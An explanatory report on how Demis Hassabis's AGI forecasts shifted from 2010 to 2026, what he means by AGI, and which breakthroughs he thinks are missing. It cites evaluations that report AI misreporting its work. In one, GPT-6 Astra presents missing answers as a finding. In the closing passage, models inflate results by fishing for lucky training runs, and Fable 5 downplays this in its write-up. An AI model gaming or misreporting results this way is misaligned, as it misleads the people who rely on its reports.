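# Demis Hassabis's forecast of AGI in five to ten years, with one or two breakthroughs still needed

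## What has Hassabis forecast, and how has the date moved?

Demis Hassabis is a British computer scientist and neuroscientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014. He was chief executive of DeepMind, and then of the enlarged Google DeepMind, until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts protein structures. In 2024 and 2025 he repeatedly told interviewers that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was probably five to ten years away and would probably take one or two major breakthroughs as well as larger models. During 2026 he shortened his forecast in steps, and by October it was two to three years.

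Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, a higher bar than some other people set. Today's leading AI systems grew out of large language models, neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text by predicting what comes next. Scaling means improving these models with more computing power, more data and larger networks, while keeping broadly the same methods.

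Hassabis's forecast is hard to pin down because he sometimes gives a range of years, sometimes a date and sometimes odds, and occasionally two of these in one conversation.

### From the 2010 plan to the end of 2025

Hassabis's oldest forecast comes from DeepMind's original business plan. In her or his introduction to a talk Hassabis gave at Stanford, McDowell (2026) recounts that he pitched the company to puzzled investors in 2010 as a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis explained in the talk that, to the founders, solving intelligence meant building AGI. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Demis Hassabis* (February 2024) that they had thought of it as "a 20-year project", which puts the finish in 2030. The 20-year estimate came from an extrapolation of computing power and algorithmic progress that his co-founder Shane Legg used to publish on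 a blog.

The next forecast in the record available here dates from May 2023, a few months into the ChatGPT boom. Bove (2023) reported in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* that Hassabis told a Wall Street Journal conference AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". Nine months later, when Patel asked for his timeline, Hassabis was more guarded. He declined to give "specific numbers" because there were too many unknowns, and said only that he "wouldn't be surprised" to see "AGI-like systems within the next decade". He was hedging on how likely this was and, with "AGI-like", on whether the systems would be AGI.

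Hassabis's forecasts varied in early 2025. In January, he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was "a handful of years away" and, within minutes, when Kantrowitz suggested a couple of years, that it was "three to five years away". In February, while in Paris for an international AI summit, he remarked to Axios (2025) on the "relatively short timelines". On stage there he gave "maybe a 50% chance in five years", which points to early 2030, according to a transcript published in Gee's *Letters #314/315* (2026). At a briefing in London on 17 March, he said AGI would start to emerge in the next five or ten years, as Newsio's *AI that can match humans at any task will be here* (2025), a repost of CNBC's report, reported. He repeated five to ten years on the American television programme 60 Minutes in April, and CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence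 according to a tech visionary* presented it as a plain prediction, without mentioning his shorter forecast from January.

Within eight weeks, Hassabis gave three forecasts for AGI: three to five years, even odds at five years, and five to ten years. He gave no sign in those interviews that he had changed his mind. He was probably speaking loosely, which is a reason not to read much into any single interview, including the recent ones.

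His forecasts were similarly loose that summer. In June he told WIRED (2025) that there was "maybe 50% chance" of AGI in the next five to ten years. In July, in *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, the podcaster Lex Fridman said that Hassabis had estimated AGI by 2030. Hassabis corrected him, saying that his estimate was a 50% chance in the next five years, "so by 2030 let's say". The correction matters because headlines tend to leave out the odds, which turns an even chance of AGI by 2030 into a prediction that it will arrive by then. In December he again said five to ten years, in an interview Axios published as *"Transformative" AGI is on the horizon, DeepMind's Hassabis says* (2025).

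### The shortening in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Hassabis said his forecast had not changed. Asked whether he stood by his 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to the Forum's transcript. Later in the same half-hour he spoke of "my timelines of five to ten years away", and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival laboratory Anthropic, who was on stage with him, answered that he wished they had five to ten years. Fortune (2026) reported the first figure as a 50% chance "within the decade", which a reader could easily take to mean within ten years.

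In February, at the AI summit in India, he forecast AGI in five to eight years, lowering the top of his range from ten years. In April, in the 20VC podcast episode *Demis Hassabis: Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, he said there was "a very good chance of it being within the next five years". He presumably meant better than even odds, but he gave no number.

Hassabis made two further statements in the same week of May. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that, speaking after Google's developer conference, he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible. He gave the Stanford talk on the Friday before 29 May, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026). In the transcript from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he expects AGI in "maybe like 20, 30 plus or minus a year". An automated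 system produced that transcript and added the stray comma. He had just said that AGI was "only a few years away", so he meant the year 2030.

In October the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) rendered that remark as three to five years, with an error of no more than one year. Its article *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) also said Hassabis had repeated the three-to-five-year figure throughout the year, and *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) gave the same figure as his earlier forecast. The conversion is tolerable, since 2029 to 2031 was roughly three to five years away, but it replaces a date and margin of error with a range that shifts with the current date. The only interview in this record where he said "three to five years" dates from January 2025.

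An interview with Ben Cohen of the Wall Street Journal prompted both articles. In it, Hassabis gave his first forecast in this record since he stopped being chief executive, saying that AGI was two to three years away. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* quotes him in its title. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) converts the forecast to 2028 or 2029. He may also have given an intermediate forecast. The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, a newsletter's digest of an interview with the news site Semafor, reports that he was forecasting two to five years by July. It deserves less weight than the transcripts because it is second-hand.

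The table sets these statements side by side. The calendar years count from the date on which he spoke.

| Date | Source | What he said | Years implied | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Patel (recalled in 2024) | "a 20-year project" | 2030 | none |
| May 2023 | Bove | "just a few years, maybe within a decade" | by 2033 | none |
| Feb 2024 | Patel | "wouldn't be surprised" by AGI-like systems within a decade | by 2034 | none |
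| Jan 2025 | Kantrowitz | "a handful of years"; "three to five years" | 2028–2030 | none |
| Feb 2025 | Gee | "maybe a 50% chance in five years" | by 2030 | 50% |
| Mar 2025 | Newsio | starts to emerge in five or ten years | 2030–2035 | none |
| Apr 2025 | CBS News | five to ten years | 2030–2035 | none |
| June 2025 | WIRED | "maybe 50% chance" in five to ten years | 2030–2035 | 50% |
| July 2025 | Fridman | 50% chance, "so by 2030 let's say" | by 2030 | 50% |
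| Dec 2025 | Axios | five to ten years | 2030–2035 | none |
| Jan 2026 | World Economic Forum | "still on the same kind of timeline" | by 2030 | 50%, from the question |
| Jan 2026 | Gee (same session) | "five to ten years away" | 2031–2036 | none |
| Feb 2026 | India summit | five to eight years | 2031–2034 | none |
| Apr 2026 | 20VC interview | within the next five years | by 2031 | "very good chance" |
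| May 2026 | Axios | around 2030, with 2029 possible | 2029–2030 | none |
| May 2026 | Stanford Graduate School of Business | 2030 "plus or minus a year" | 2029–2031 | none |
| By July 2026 | The AI Corner | two to five years | 2028–2031 | none |
| Oct 2026 | Kanchwala | two to three years | 2028–2029 | none |

### A moving window and a fixed date

Hassabis's "five to ten years" is counted from the date he says it. In April 2025 it meant 2030 to 2035. By January 2026 it meant 2031 to 2036, so repeating the phrase had pushed his forecast back nine months, presumably without his intending it. Someone who consistently predicted AGI in 2030 would have to say "five years" in 2025 and "four years" in 2026, and would seem to be predicting an earlier date even though the forecast had not changed.

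Eighteen months passed between the 60 Minutes interview in April 2025 and the Wall Street Journal interview in October 2026, so Hassabis's original forecast of five to ten years would have become three and a half to eight and a half. He said two to three instead, which made the near end a year and a half earlier and the far end five and a half years earlier. Most of the revision comes from dropping the late dates, since his range no longer allows for AGI arriving in the mid-2030s.

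The change looks much smaller when measured from May 2026. The middle of Hassabis's Stanford range is 2030, about a year later than the middle of his October range, which is the spring of 2029. His forecast has hardly changed in the 21 months since January 2025, because three to five years from then is 2028 to 2030, and the October 2026 forecast is a slightly narrower range within that period.

In July 2025 Hassabis told Fridman, in effect, that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, which makes 2030 his median date. A month earlier he had given WIRED a vaguer forecast, a 50% chance in five to ten years. If he meant that the chance reaches 50% somewhere in that window, the median lies between 2030 and 2035. If he meant that half the probability falls inside the window, at most half can fall before 2030 and at most half after 2035, so the median again lies between those years. On either reading,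 the WIRED forecast is the weaker claim, because even odds by 2030 imply at least even odds by 2035, but not the reverse. The two forecasts agree only if the median is 2030, the start of the window.

Most of the 2025 statements can be read charitably as one consistent forecast, with even odds of AGI within five years and most of the remaining probability falling before ten. "Five to ten years" would then describe the later half of Hassabis's distribution, and "50% by 2030" would mark where that half begins. Hassabis told 20VC that he has "a probability distribution around the timings" but did not describe its shape, so this reading is a reconstruction.

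### Has the forecast been on track since 2010?

Hassabis thinks his original timeline has held. He told Patel in 2024 that the 20-year project was on track, which he found "kind of amazing", since the usual joke about such projects is that they stay 20 years away. He told WIRED it was "dead on track". When the 20VC interviewer asked in April 2026 whether AGI now seemed closer than he used to think, he replied "Not really", and said that the founders' prediction of around 20 years was holding up.

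Part of the record supports Hassabis's claim that his date has held steady. The 2010 plan points to 2030, as do the even odds he gave in Paris, repeated to Fridman and stood by at Davos. The Stanford forecast is centred on the same year. Sixteen years is a long time to keep to one date in a field where, as he recalls, almost everyone in 2010 thought AI was a dead end. This report takes the 2010 figure from his own recollections in 2024 and 2026, although he points out that Legg's posts are still online to check.

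The ranges Hassabis gave the public do not fit a 20-year project on track for 2030. If AGI was five to ten years away in the spring of 2025, the earliest date was 2030 and the midpoint was late 2032. A project that finishes on time only in the best case is running late. The India forecast has the same problem, since its earliest date is 2031. Since October the problem has been the reverse, because finishing in 2028 or 2029 would be early. "On track" is a fair description of his central date up to May 2026, but a poor one of the public ranges, which lengthened in early 2025 and then shrank quickly. His "Not really" of April 2026 was out of date within about six weeks.

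### The reasons he gave

Hassabis explained the shorter forecast most fully in May 2026. He told Axios that it reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, and he pointed to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, saying "We can see agents really happening now". At Stanford he added that agents and the use of software tools had that year become "genuinely useful in people's workflows". He was persuaded by the combination of several advances that had come earlier than he expected.

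Outsiders can roughly check the part about agents by looking at what people use them for. His confidence in the technical path is harder to assess because it rests partly on research that only the laboratories see. It is also a little hard to reconcile with the April interview, where he said that progress in most areas was ahead of his expectations but that his date had not really changed. Presumably he kept the date because some capabilities were still missing, such as learning after training has ended. If so, his view of those capabilities changed between April and October, and he has not explained why in any detail.

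Hassabis has also discussed self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the work of building their successors. At Davos in January, he said it was unproven whether that loop could close without a human in it, but that it "could speed things up" if it did. By May he was describing a "soft self-improvement" already under way, in which coding agents make engineers much more productive but the systems do not yet get better by themselves. He did not give this as a reason for the new date, but self-improvement was the one thing he had named in January that might shorten his timeline, and by his own account it had partly begun.

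Hassabis also chose some of his language for effect. At the developer conference he declared that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", using "singularity" to mean the era that AGI will open. He told Axios that he had chosen such terms because they were "a little bit provocative" and he wanted governments and economists to prepare. He was talking about his wording, not his dates, and he may sincerely expect what he warns about. Still, he wanted his audience to feel that time was short when he made his 2026 forecasts, which is some reason to give more weight to the evidence he cites than to the dates themselves.

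The published reasons for Hassabis's latest and largest claim, his October forecast of two to three years, are thin. 澎湃新闻 names the progress of Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also leads, as one basis for the new forecast, and lists the company's $2.1 billion funding round and plans for a first human trial. It doesn't quote him linking that progress to the forecast. Isomorphic builds specialised systems for designing drugs, so their success would be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

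## What does Hassabis mean by AGI, and why do uneven abilities fall short of it?

Hassabis's definition of AGI has changed much less than his predicted dates for it. He explains the definition most fully in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation with Manyika, a senior Google colleague. His standard is the human mind, with all its cognitive capabilities, because the brain is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible. He argues that we can't be sure a machine is fully general until it matches everything the brain's design can do.

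The brain shows that a machine that matched it would be general, but not that a machine has to match it. One with rather different strengths might also qualify, though Hassabis can fairly say that we would have no known example to check it against.

Hassabis means the "all" in his definition of AGI literally. At Davos in January 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that the definition included the creativity of Einstein, Picasso and Mozart. He also included "physical intelligence", the control that elite athletes have over their bodies, and said that robotics was still well short of it. Bodily skill doesn't fit easily in a definition about cognition, and he often leaves it out. Whether he counts it affects any date he gives for AGI.

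Kantrowitz had just told Hassabis that Sam Altman, chief executive of rival OpenAI, wished everyone would agree that AGI had already arrived. Hassabis answered that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain", and later asked why companies that thought AGI was around the corner would bother with advertising. He has a commercial interest too, since a high bar stops a competitor from claiming to have reached AGI before Google. But he didn't invent his definition to answer Altman, since he had given Kantrowitz the same one a year earlier, before Altman made the remark.

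By Hassabis's definition, an AGI must perform consistently, with no glaring weaknesses in some areas alongside expert skill in others. It must also be able to invent, which includes posing new problems as well as solving old ones.

### Consistency

Hassabis sometimes calls current systems "jagged intelligences". In the 20VC interview, which Versolexis transcribed, he explains that they can be amazing when someone phrases a question one way and fail at elementary things when the wording changes slightly. That is why he objects to the label "PhD-level". At a conference in September 2025, he called his competitors' talk of "PhD intelligences" nonsense, according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025). He granted that the models had some abilities at that level but said they lacked the rest, and that a chatbot could still make mistakes in school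 mathematics or simple counting.

Jaggedness in this sense covers two problems. A model may be weak in a whole subject, which users can learn and plan around. It may also be weak on certain wordings of a question it can otherwise answer, which is much harder to plan around because nobody knows in advance which wordings those are.

Some of his examples are out of date. He told Manyika that language models couldn't learn a new game. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out what to do in unfamiliar environments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for that model. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Learning within one session is less than learning permanently, but many people would still call it learning a new game.

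Tests on ordinary office work give Hassabis better support. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output by hand against the standard it expects of employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and that a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

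One failure in that round illustrates Hassabis's complaint. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A capable research student might also set the limit too low, but would probably notice the error before reporting its effects as a finding.

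Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

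I would not lean too hard on a handful of tasks from one organisation, graded by its own staff.

Hong and colleagues also warn that a model that earns 65% of the marks isn't necessarily 65% of the way to automation, because it may be earning the easier marks. Still, two models tie on benchmarks but score 17 points apart on real work, which suggests that benchmarks miss much of what an employer cares about. The shortfall on real work may also be shrinking fast. If the two rounds are comparable, the best Claude score rose from 65% to 82% in under a month, while OpenAI's didn't change.

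Consistency also includes knowing what one doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on a broad range of topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right. If it answers 20 of the other 40 wrongly and admits ignorance on the rest, its rate is 50%, though only 20% of all its replies are wrong. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate than Astra on the same test, so a model can know more than almost any other and still often guess when it doesn't know the answer. In late October the firm had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4%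 for Gemini 4 Argon. This wide spread suggests that guessing depends more on how each company trains its models than on a fixed limit of the technology.

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It proposes a single score, weighted equally across ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories.

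Their bar is lower than Hassabis's, since a well-educated adult needn't be Einstein. Adding up the scores also hides jaggedness, because a system with nine perfect scores and a zero would get 90%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give the same system zero. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article cited a calculation that penalises uneven profiles and cuts GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%. Hassabis has never offered a formula, but his talk of "holes" fits the geometric mean much better than a simple total.

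### Invention and the Einstein test

Hassabis thinks that asking the right question is the hardest part of science. He uses Go as an example from games. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016 and found strategies that no human had played, but he wants to know whether a system could invent a game as elegant as Go.

His example from physics has become known as the Einstein test. Experimenters pick a year shortly before one of Einstein's discoveries, train a system only on what people knew by then, and see whether it makes the discovery without hints. Hassabis told Manyika that for now the answer was "clearly no".

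Reports disagree about the cutoff year. Kanchwala gives 1911, with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, as the target. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, gives 1901, with the papers of 1905 as the target, including special relativity, his theory of space and time for moving bodies. Hassabis has described both tests himself. He used 1901 and special relativity at the September 2025 conference, and 1910 and general relativity with Manyika. 程 is therefore wrong to date the idea to February 2026.

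The two versions require different things. By 1910 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same from inside a closed box, which was his starting point for general relativity. A system with the later cutoff would therefore begin with that idea, but it would still have to do the work that took him another eight years.

Either version would be hard to run properly. Existing models were trained on thousands of texts about relativity, so the experimenters would have to train a new one from scratch. Old texts often survive in later editions with modern prefaces and notes, and a few pages on curved spacetime could spoil the result. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models are trained on, so a failure might only show that the model had too little training data. The people who write its practice problems would also know the answer,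 and could hint at it through the problems they choose.

Scoring is also difficult, because a system that produced ten thousand theories might include relativity among them, and a judge with hindsight would spot it at once. A fairer test would make the system pick its own best theory. Hassabis partly avoids these problems. He told Manyika that he would want several examples of new physics, or of conjectures that mathematicians agree are deeply meaningful, before he treated a system as even a candidate for AGI. That standard doesn't require purged training data, though it might take years to establish whether a new theory was any good.

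### Proving a conjecture and posing one

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list the main events in mathematics in 2026: in May AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years, in September OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, and in October it released hundreds more solutions. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude system had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that, according to the hypothesis, the prime numbers never stray too far from their expected distribution. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent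 mathematicians verified the proof the next day with several checking programs.

Hassabis had more or less ruled out this kind of evidence in advance. He told Manyika that AI couldn't come up with a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis, and that doing so was much harder than solving a difficult problem. At Davos he said it didn't matter how many Erdős problems a system solved. Yates thinks the Riemann proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, after AlphaGo's most famous move. On Hassabis's view, the comparison fits but makes the proof seem less significant, because AlphaGo made that move in a game people had invented.

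His distinction between proving and posing is not clean. To prove something hard, a mathematician has to guess useful intermediate statements and sometimes define new objects, and guessing well is a form of posing. Claude may have done a good deal of this in those 17 million lines, but it is difficult to find out. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof ought to give people understanding. The difficulty of understanding this one is no reason to doubt the theorem, but it matters for invention, because other scientists can't yet use an idea buried in code the way they could use relativity.

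It is also not obvious that posing a conjecture is always harder than proving it. Riemann stated his conjecture in a short paper in 1859 and turned to other work, and the proof took 167 years.

Clear cases of an AI supplying the new concept are hard to find. In 2021 DeepMind researchers used a neural network to detect an unexpected relationship between two ways of describing knots, but mathematicians turned it into a conjecture and proved it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, but those problems already existed. These cases, together with Epoch's finding that models reuse existing ideas, still support Hassabis's "not yet" on invention, though the case for it is narrower than in January.

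### Is the bar too high?

Few people could pass the Einstein test, and no one has matched Einstein, Mozart and an Olympic athlete all at once. Kantrowitz made a similar point to Hassabis, suggesting that a system able to do all those things would be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans have done each of them with an ordinary human brain. He reserves "superintelligence" for what no human brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

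I find that only half convincing.

In his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis stresses the brain's potential to learn almost anything. On that reading, an AGI needn't start with every talent, as long as it could acquire any of them. This answers a sceptic who might reasonably object that a machine with all those talents would outdo every person who has ever lived.

Another objection is that a jagged system can transform the economy anyway. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that AI's impact is very uneven across the economy and will become more so, which is why they built their benchmark around fields such as chip design and cybersecurity. Hassabis can accept all of this, because his definition concerns minds rather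 than output. Unevenness still costs money, as Epoch's results show, because someone has to check and repair work that is 65% right. But Epoch has already partly automated one job, making basic charts, without waiting for progress on the other tasks. Large economic effects could therefore come well before AGI in Hassabis's sense, so his date is a poor guide to when they will start.

A demanding definition also lets a forecaster keep saying indefinitely that AGI hasn't arrived. Hassabis has some defense against this charge. He has kept the same core wording since at least January 2025, he has named feats that would impress him, and he has been moving his date earlier, which suggests he isn't trying to delay being judged. But he has never fixed the details. He hasn't settled on a cutoff year for the Einstein test, or said who would judge a new game or how many weaknesses a system may have,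 and he includes physical skill in his list only some of the time. So he and a critic could look at the same system in 2029 and disagree about whether his forecast had come true.

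## Which breakthroughs does he think are missing, and have any arrived?

In the December 2025 interview behind Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks*, Hassabis said that AGI would require, at a minimum, scaling up today's models. He guessed that one or two big breakthroughs would also turn out to be necessary. He meant breakthroughs at "Transformer level or AlphaGo level", and did not count the steady run of smaller innovations, including those that go into scaling.

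That is a demanding standard. The Transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Earlier language networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time. A Transformer learns how the words in a passage relate to one another, and it processes them all at once during training, so engineers can spread the work over thousands of chips. Nearly every large language model uses it. AlphaGo combined neural networks, which suggested moves and judged positions, with a search that looked ahead along the most promising lines. It improved by playing against itself, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat actions that earn a reward.

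Nobody could have been sure in 2017 how important the Transformer would be. Its inventors tested it mainly on translation, and ChatGPT came five years later. An equally important advance may already have been published, or exist inside a laboratory, without anyone having recognised it.

### Scaling and invention

Hassabis made a similar argument in February 2024, when he told Patel that larger models were "a necessary, but probably insufficient component" of AGI. He wanted to add planning like that of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned chess and Go without studying human games. About half of DeepMind's effort went into scaling and half into inventing the next designs, and his "loose" bet was that AGI would need both. He described the same split on DeepMind's podcast at the end of 2025, according to a transcript by Versolexis.

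On that podcast he also said that scaling had diminishing returns but had not hit a wall. He said a new model no longer doubled its predecessor's scores, but the gains were well worth the money. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him taking much the same view in the 20VC interview of April 2026, where he said the returns were "a bit less than they were at the start". According to 澎湃新闻, he named computing power as the biggest bottleneck at the time. Computing power also matters to the search for new ideas, because researchers need chips to try out new designs as well as to enlarge old ones.

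Hassabis has underestimated scaling before. He told Patel that five or more years earlier he would have said that learning abstract concepts might require another algorithmic breakthrough. Large models then learned something like concepts from text alone, along with more about the physical world than he had expected. Some of the abilities he now lists as missing could also come from scaling.

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis says it "remains to be seen" whether existing ideas will be enough, though if pushed he leans towards needing new ones. He rejects the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that large language models are a dead end. Hassabis thinks the only debate is whether they are a key component of AGI or the whole of it.

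### The missing abilities

Continual learning is first on the list he gave Kantrowitz. A company trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, and then releases it with the weights fixed. Anything new a user tells the model stays in the text of the conversation and doesn't change the weights. Kantrowitz called this a "goldfish brain". Further training doesn't easily fix this, because the same weights support many skills, and adjusting them for a new task tends to damage the old skills.

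Hassabis takes his precedents from games, where a version of AlphaGo could keep learning on top of what it already knew. Games are easy to practice and have a clear winner, and he admitted that the methods might not carry over to the real world. Google had just released Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its assistant draw on a user's data. He called it "baby steps" because he wants learning that changes the model itself, which he said had "not been cracked yet".

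Other researchers have built parts of it. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) surveys work on self-improving AI since 2022, including models that write their own training material and models that set themselves problems and learn from the answers. In one such system, R-Zero, the answers that the model treats as correct become less reliable over successive rounds. The survey concludes that the self-improvement shown publicly is still partial, with people setting the goals, tests and budget. None of these systems can properly learn a job over several months of doing it. Unless a laboratory has an unpublished solution, the problem remains unsolved.

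Long-term memory overlaps with continual learning, but engineers can also get some of it in other ways, such as by lengthening a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A standard Transformer compares every word in the window with every other, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. Hassabis would like windows that are more efficient as well as longer, keeping what matters and dropping the rest, as the brain does.

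Meanwhile, developers let agents keep notes. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 describes a method called ACE, in which an agent maintains a handbook of lessons from earlier tasks. The agent adds or corrects individual entries instead of rewriting the whole handbook, because repeated rewriting would lose detail. Notes like these probably close much of the gap for facts, but they help less with skills. An agent can record that a client dislikes long letters, but a good lawyer's sense of which argument will persuade a court is hard to write down.

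Hassabis uses "hierarchical planning" to mean planning on several timescales at once. His example is a student who spends four years on a degree to get a better job ten years from now. That plan contains smaller ones for this term and this afternoon, and a failed exam disrupts some of them but not others. He told Kantrowitz that current systems could only make short-term plans "over one timescale". An agent today typically writes a list of steps, works through it and revises it when something goes wrong.

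Some of the best evidence on longer tasks comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's researchers use agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

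If a six-hour task were just two three-hour tasks in a row, and the agent had a 46% chance of completing each, it would finish only about 21% of the six-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents did clearly better than that, so they may be recovering from mistakes along the way, which is one purpose of planning. Or the researchers may delegate only the long tasks that suit an agent. OpenAI cautions that changes in what people delegate could explain some of the rise since March. In either case, eight hours is far shorter than ten years.

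Agents do sometimes run for longer. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, the startup Weco announced in July that one of its agents had spent eight days rewriting another agent's code and had beaten a version that engineers had tuned for two years. Some of the speed-ups it found were false. It also had a score to improve throughout, which is much easier than having to work out what to aim for.

World models are Hassabis's "longest-standing passion". He thinks language leaves out much of how objects move and how it feels to handle them, and that a robot or an assistant in smart glasses will need that knowledge. DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a scene that responds as someone moves through it, and its agent SIMA 2 follows instructions inside video games. DeepMind has put SIMA 2 into worlds that Genie generates on the fly, which might one day provide unlimited practice.

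He told the podcast that a system able to generate a realistic world must "in a sense" have understood it, but that doesn't follow. An animator can make water look right without being able to predict where it will go, and Hassabis conceded to Kantrowitz that Google's video model looks realistic without getting the physics completely right. DeepMind was using game engines to build a test to measure such errors. Progress is easier to see here than on his other candidates, but the evidence is mostly DeepMind's own demonstrations.

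### Have reasoning models already supplied the planning?

Part of what Hassabis asked for in February 2024 arrived within seven months. He had talked to Patel about chaining lines of reasoning together and searching through huge numbers of possibilities. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a mathematics or coding problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Hassabis had also told Patel that older reinforcement-learning ideas needed to come back and be combined with large models, so he deserves some credit for foresight.

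Reasoning models plan somewhat differently from AlphaGo, which builds a tree of possible continuations, scores the branches and concentrates its search on the best of them. A reasoning model mostly writes a single line of thought and backs up, in words, when it detects a mistake. At the end of 2025 Hassabis thought such systems were perhaps "only 50% of the way there", because they didn't consistently use the extra time to check their output. He also still thought one or two breakthroughs were needed, more than a year after o1, so he can't have thought that reasoning models had supplied everything that was missing.

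The mathematical proofs of 2026 suggest that 50% is low for problems with checkable answers, though it may still be about right for other problems. In 2024 Patel pointed out that a game of Go has a winner and asked what the equivalent would be for a language model's thoughts. Hassabis agreed that real-world goals were harder to specify. Reasoning models are probably as big an advance as AlphaGo, but that advance has fully arrived only in fields where a program can check the work.

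### Could AI find the missing advance?

If AI systems could do research by themselves, they might find whatever breakthroughs are missing. Epoch AI tested a small version of this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The group asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one, giving each model 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access. It judged the results against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes.

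Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique slowed training, and at equal running time the figure was 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying methods it already knew. In the full report of the same title, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%. Both models inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a good one. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

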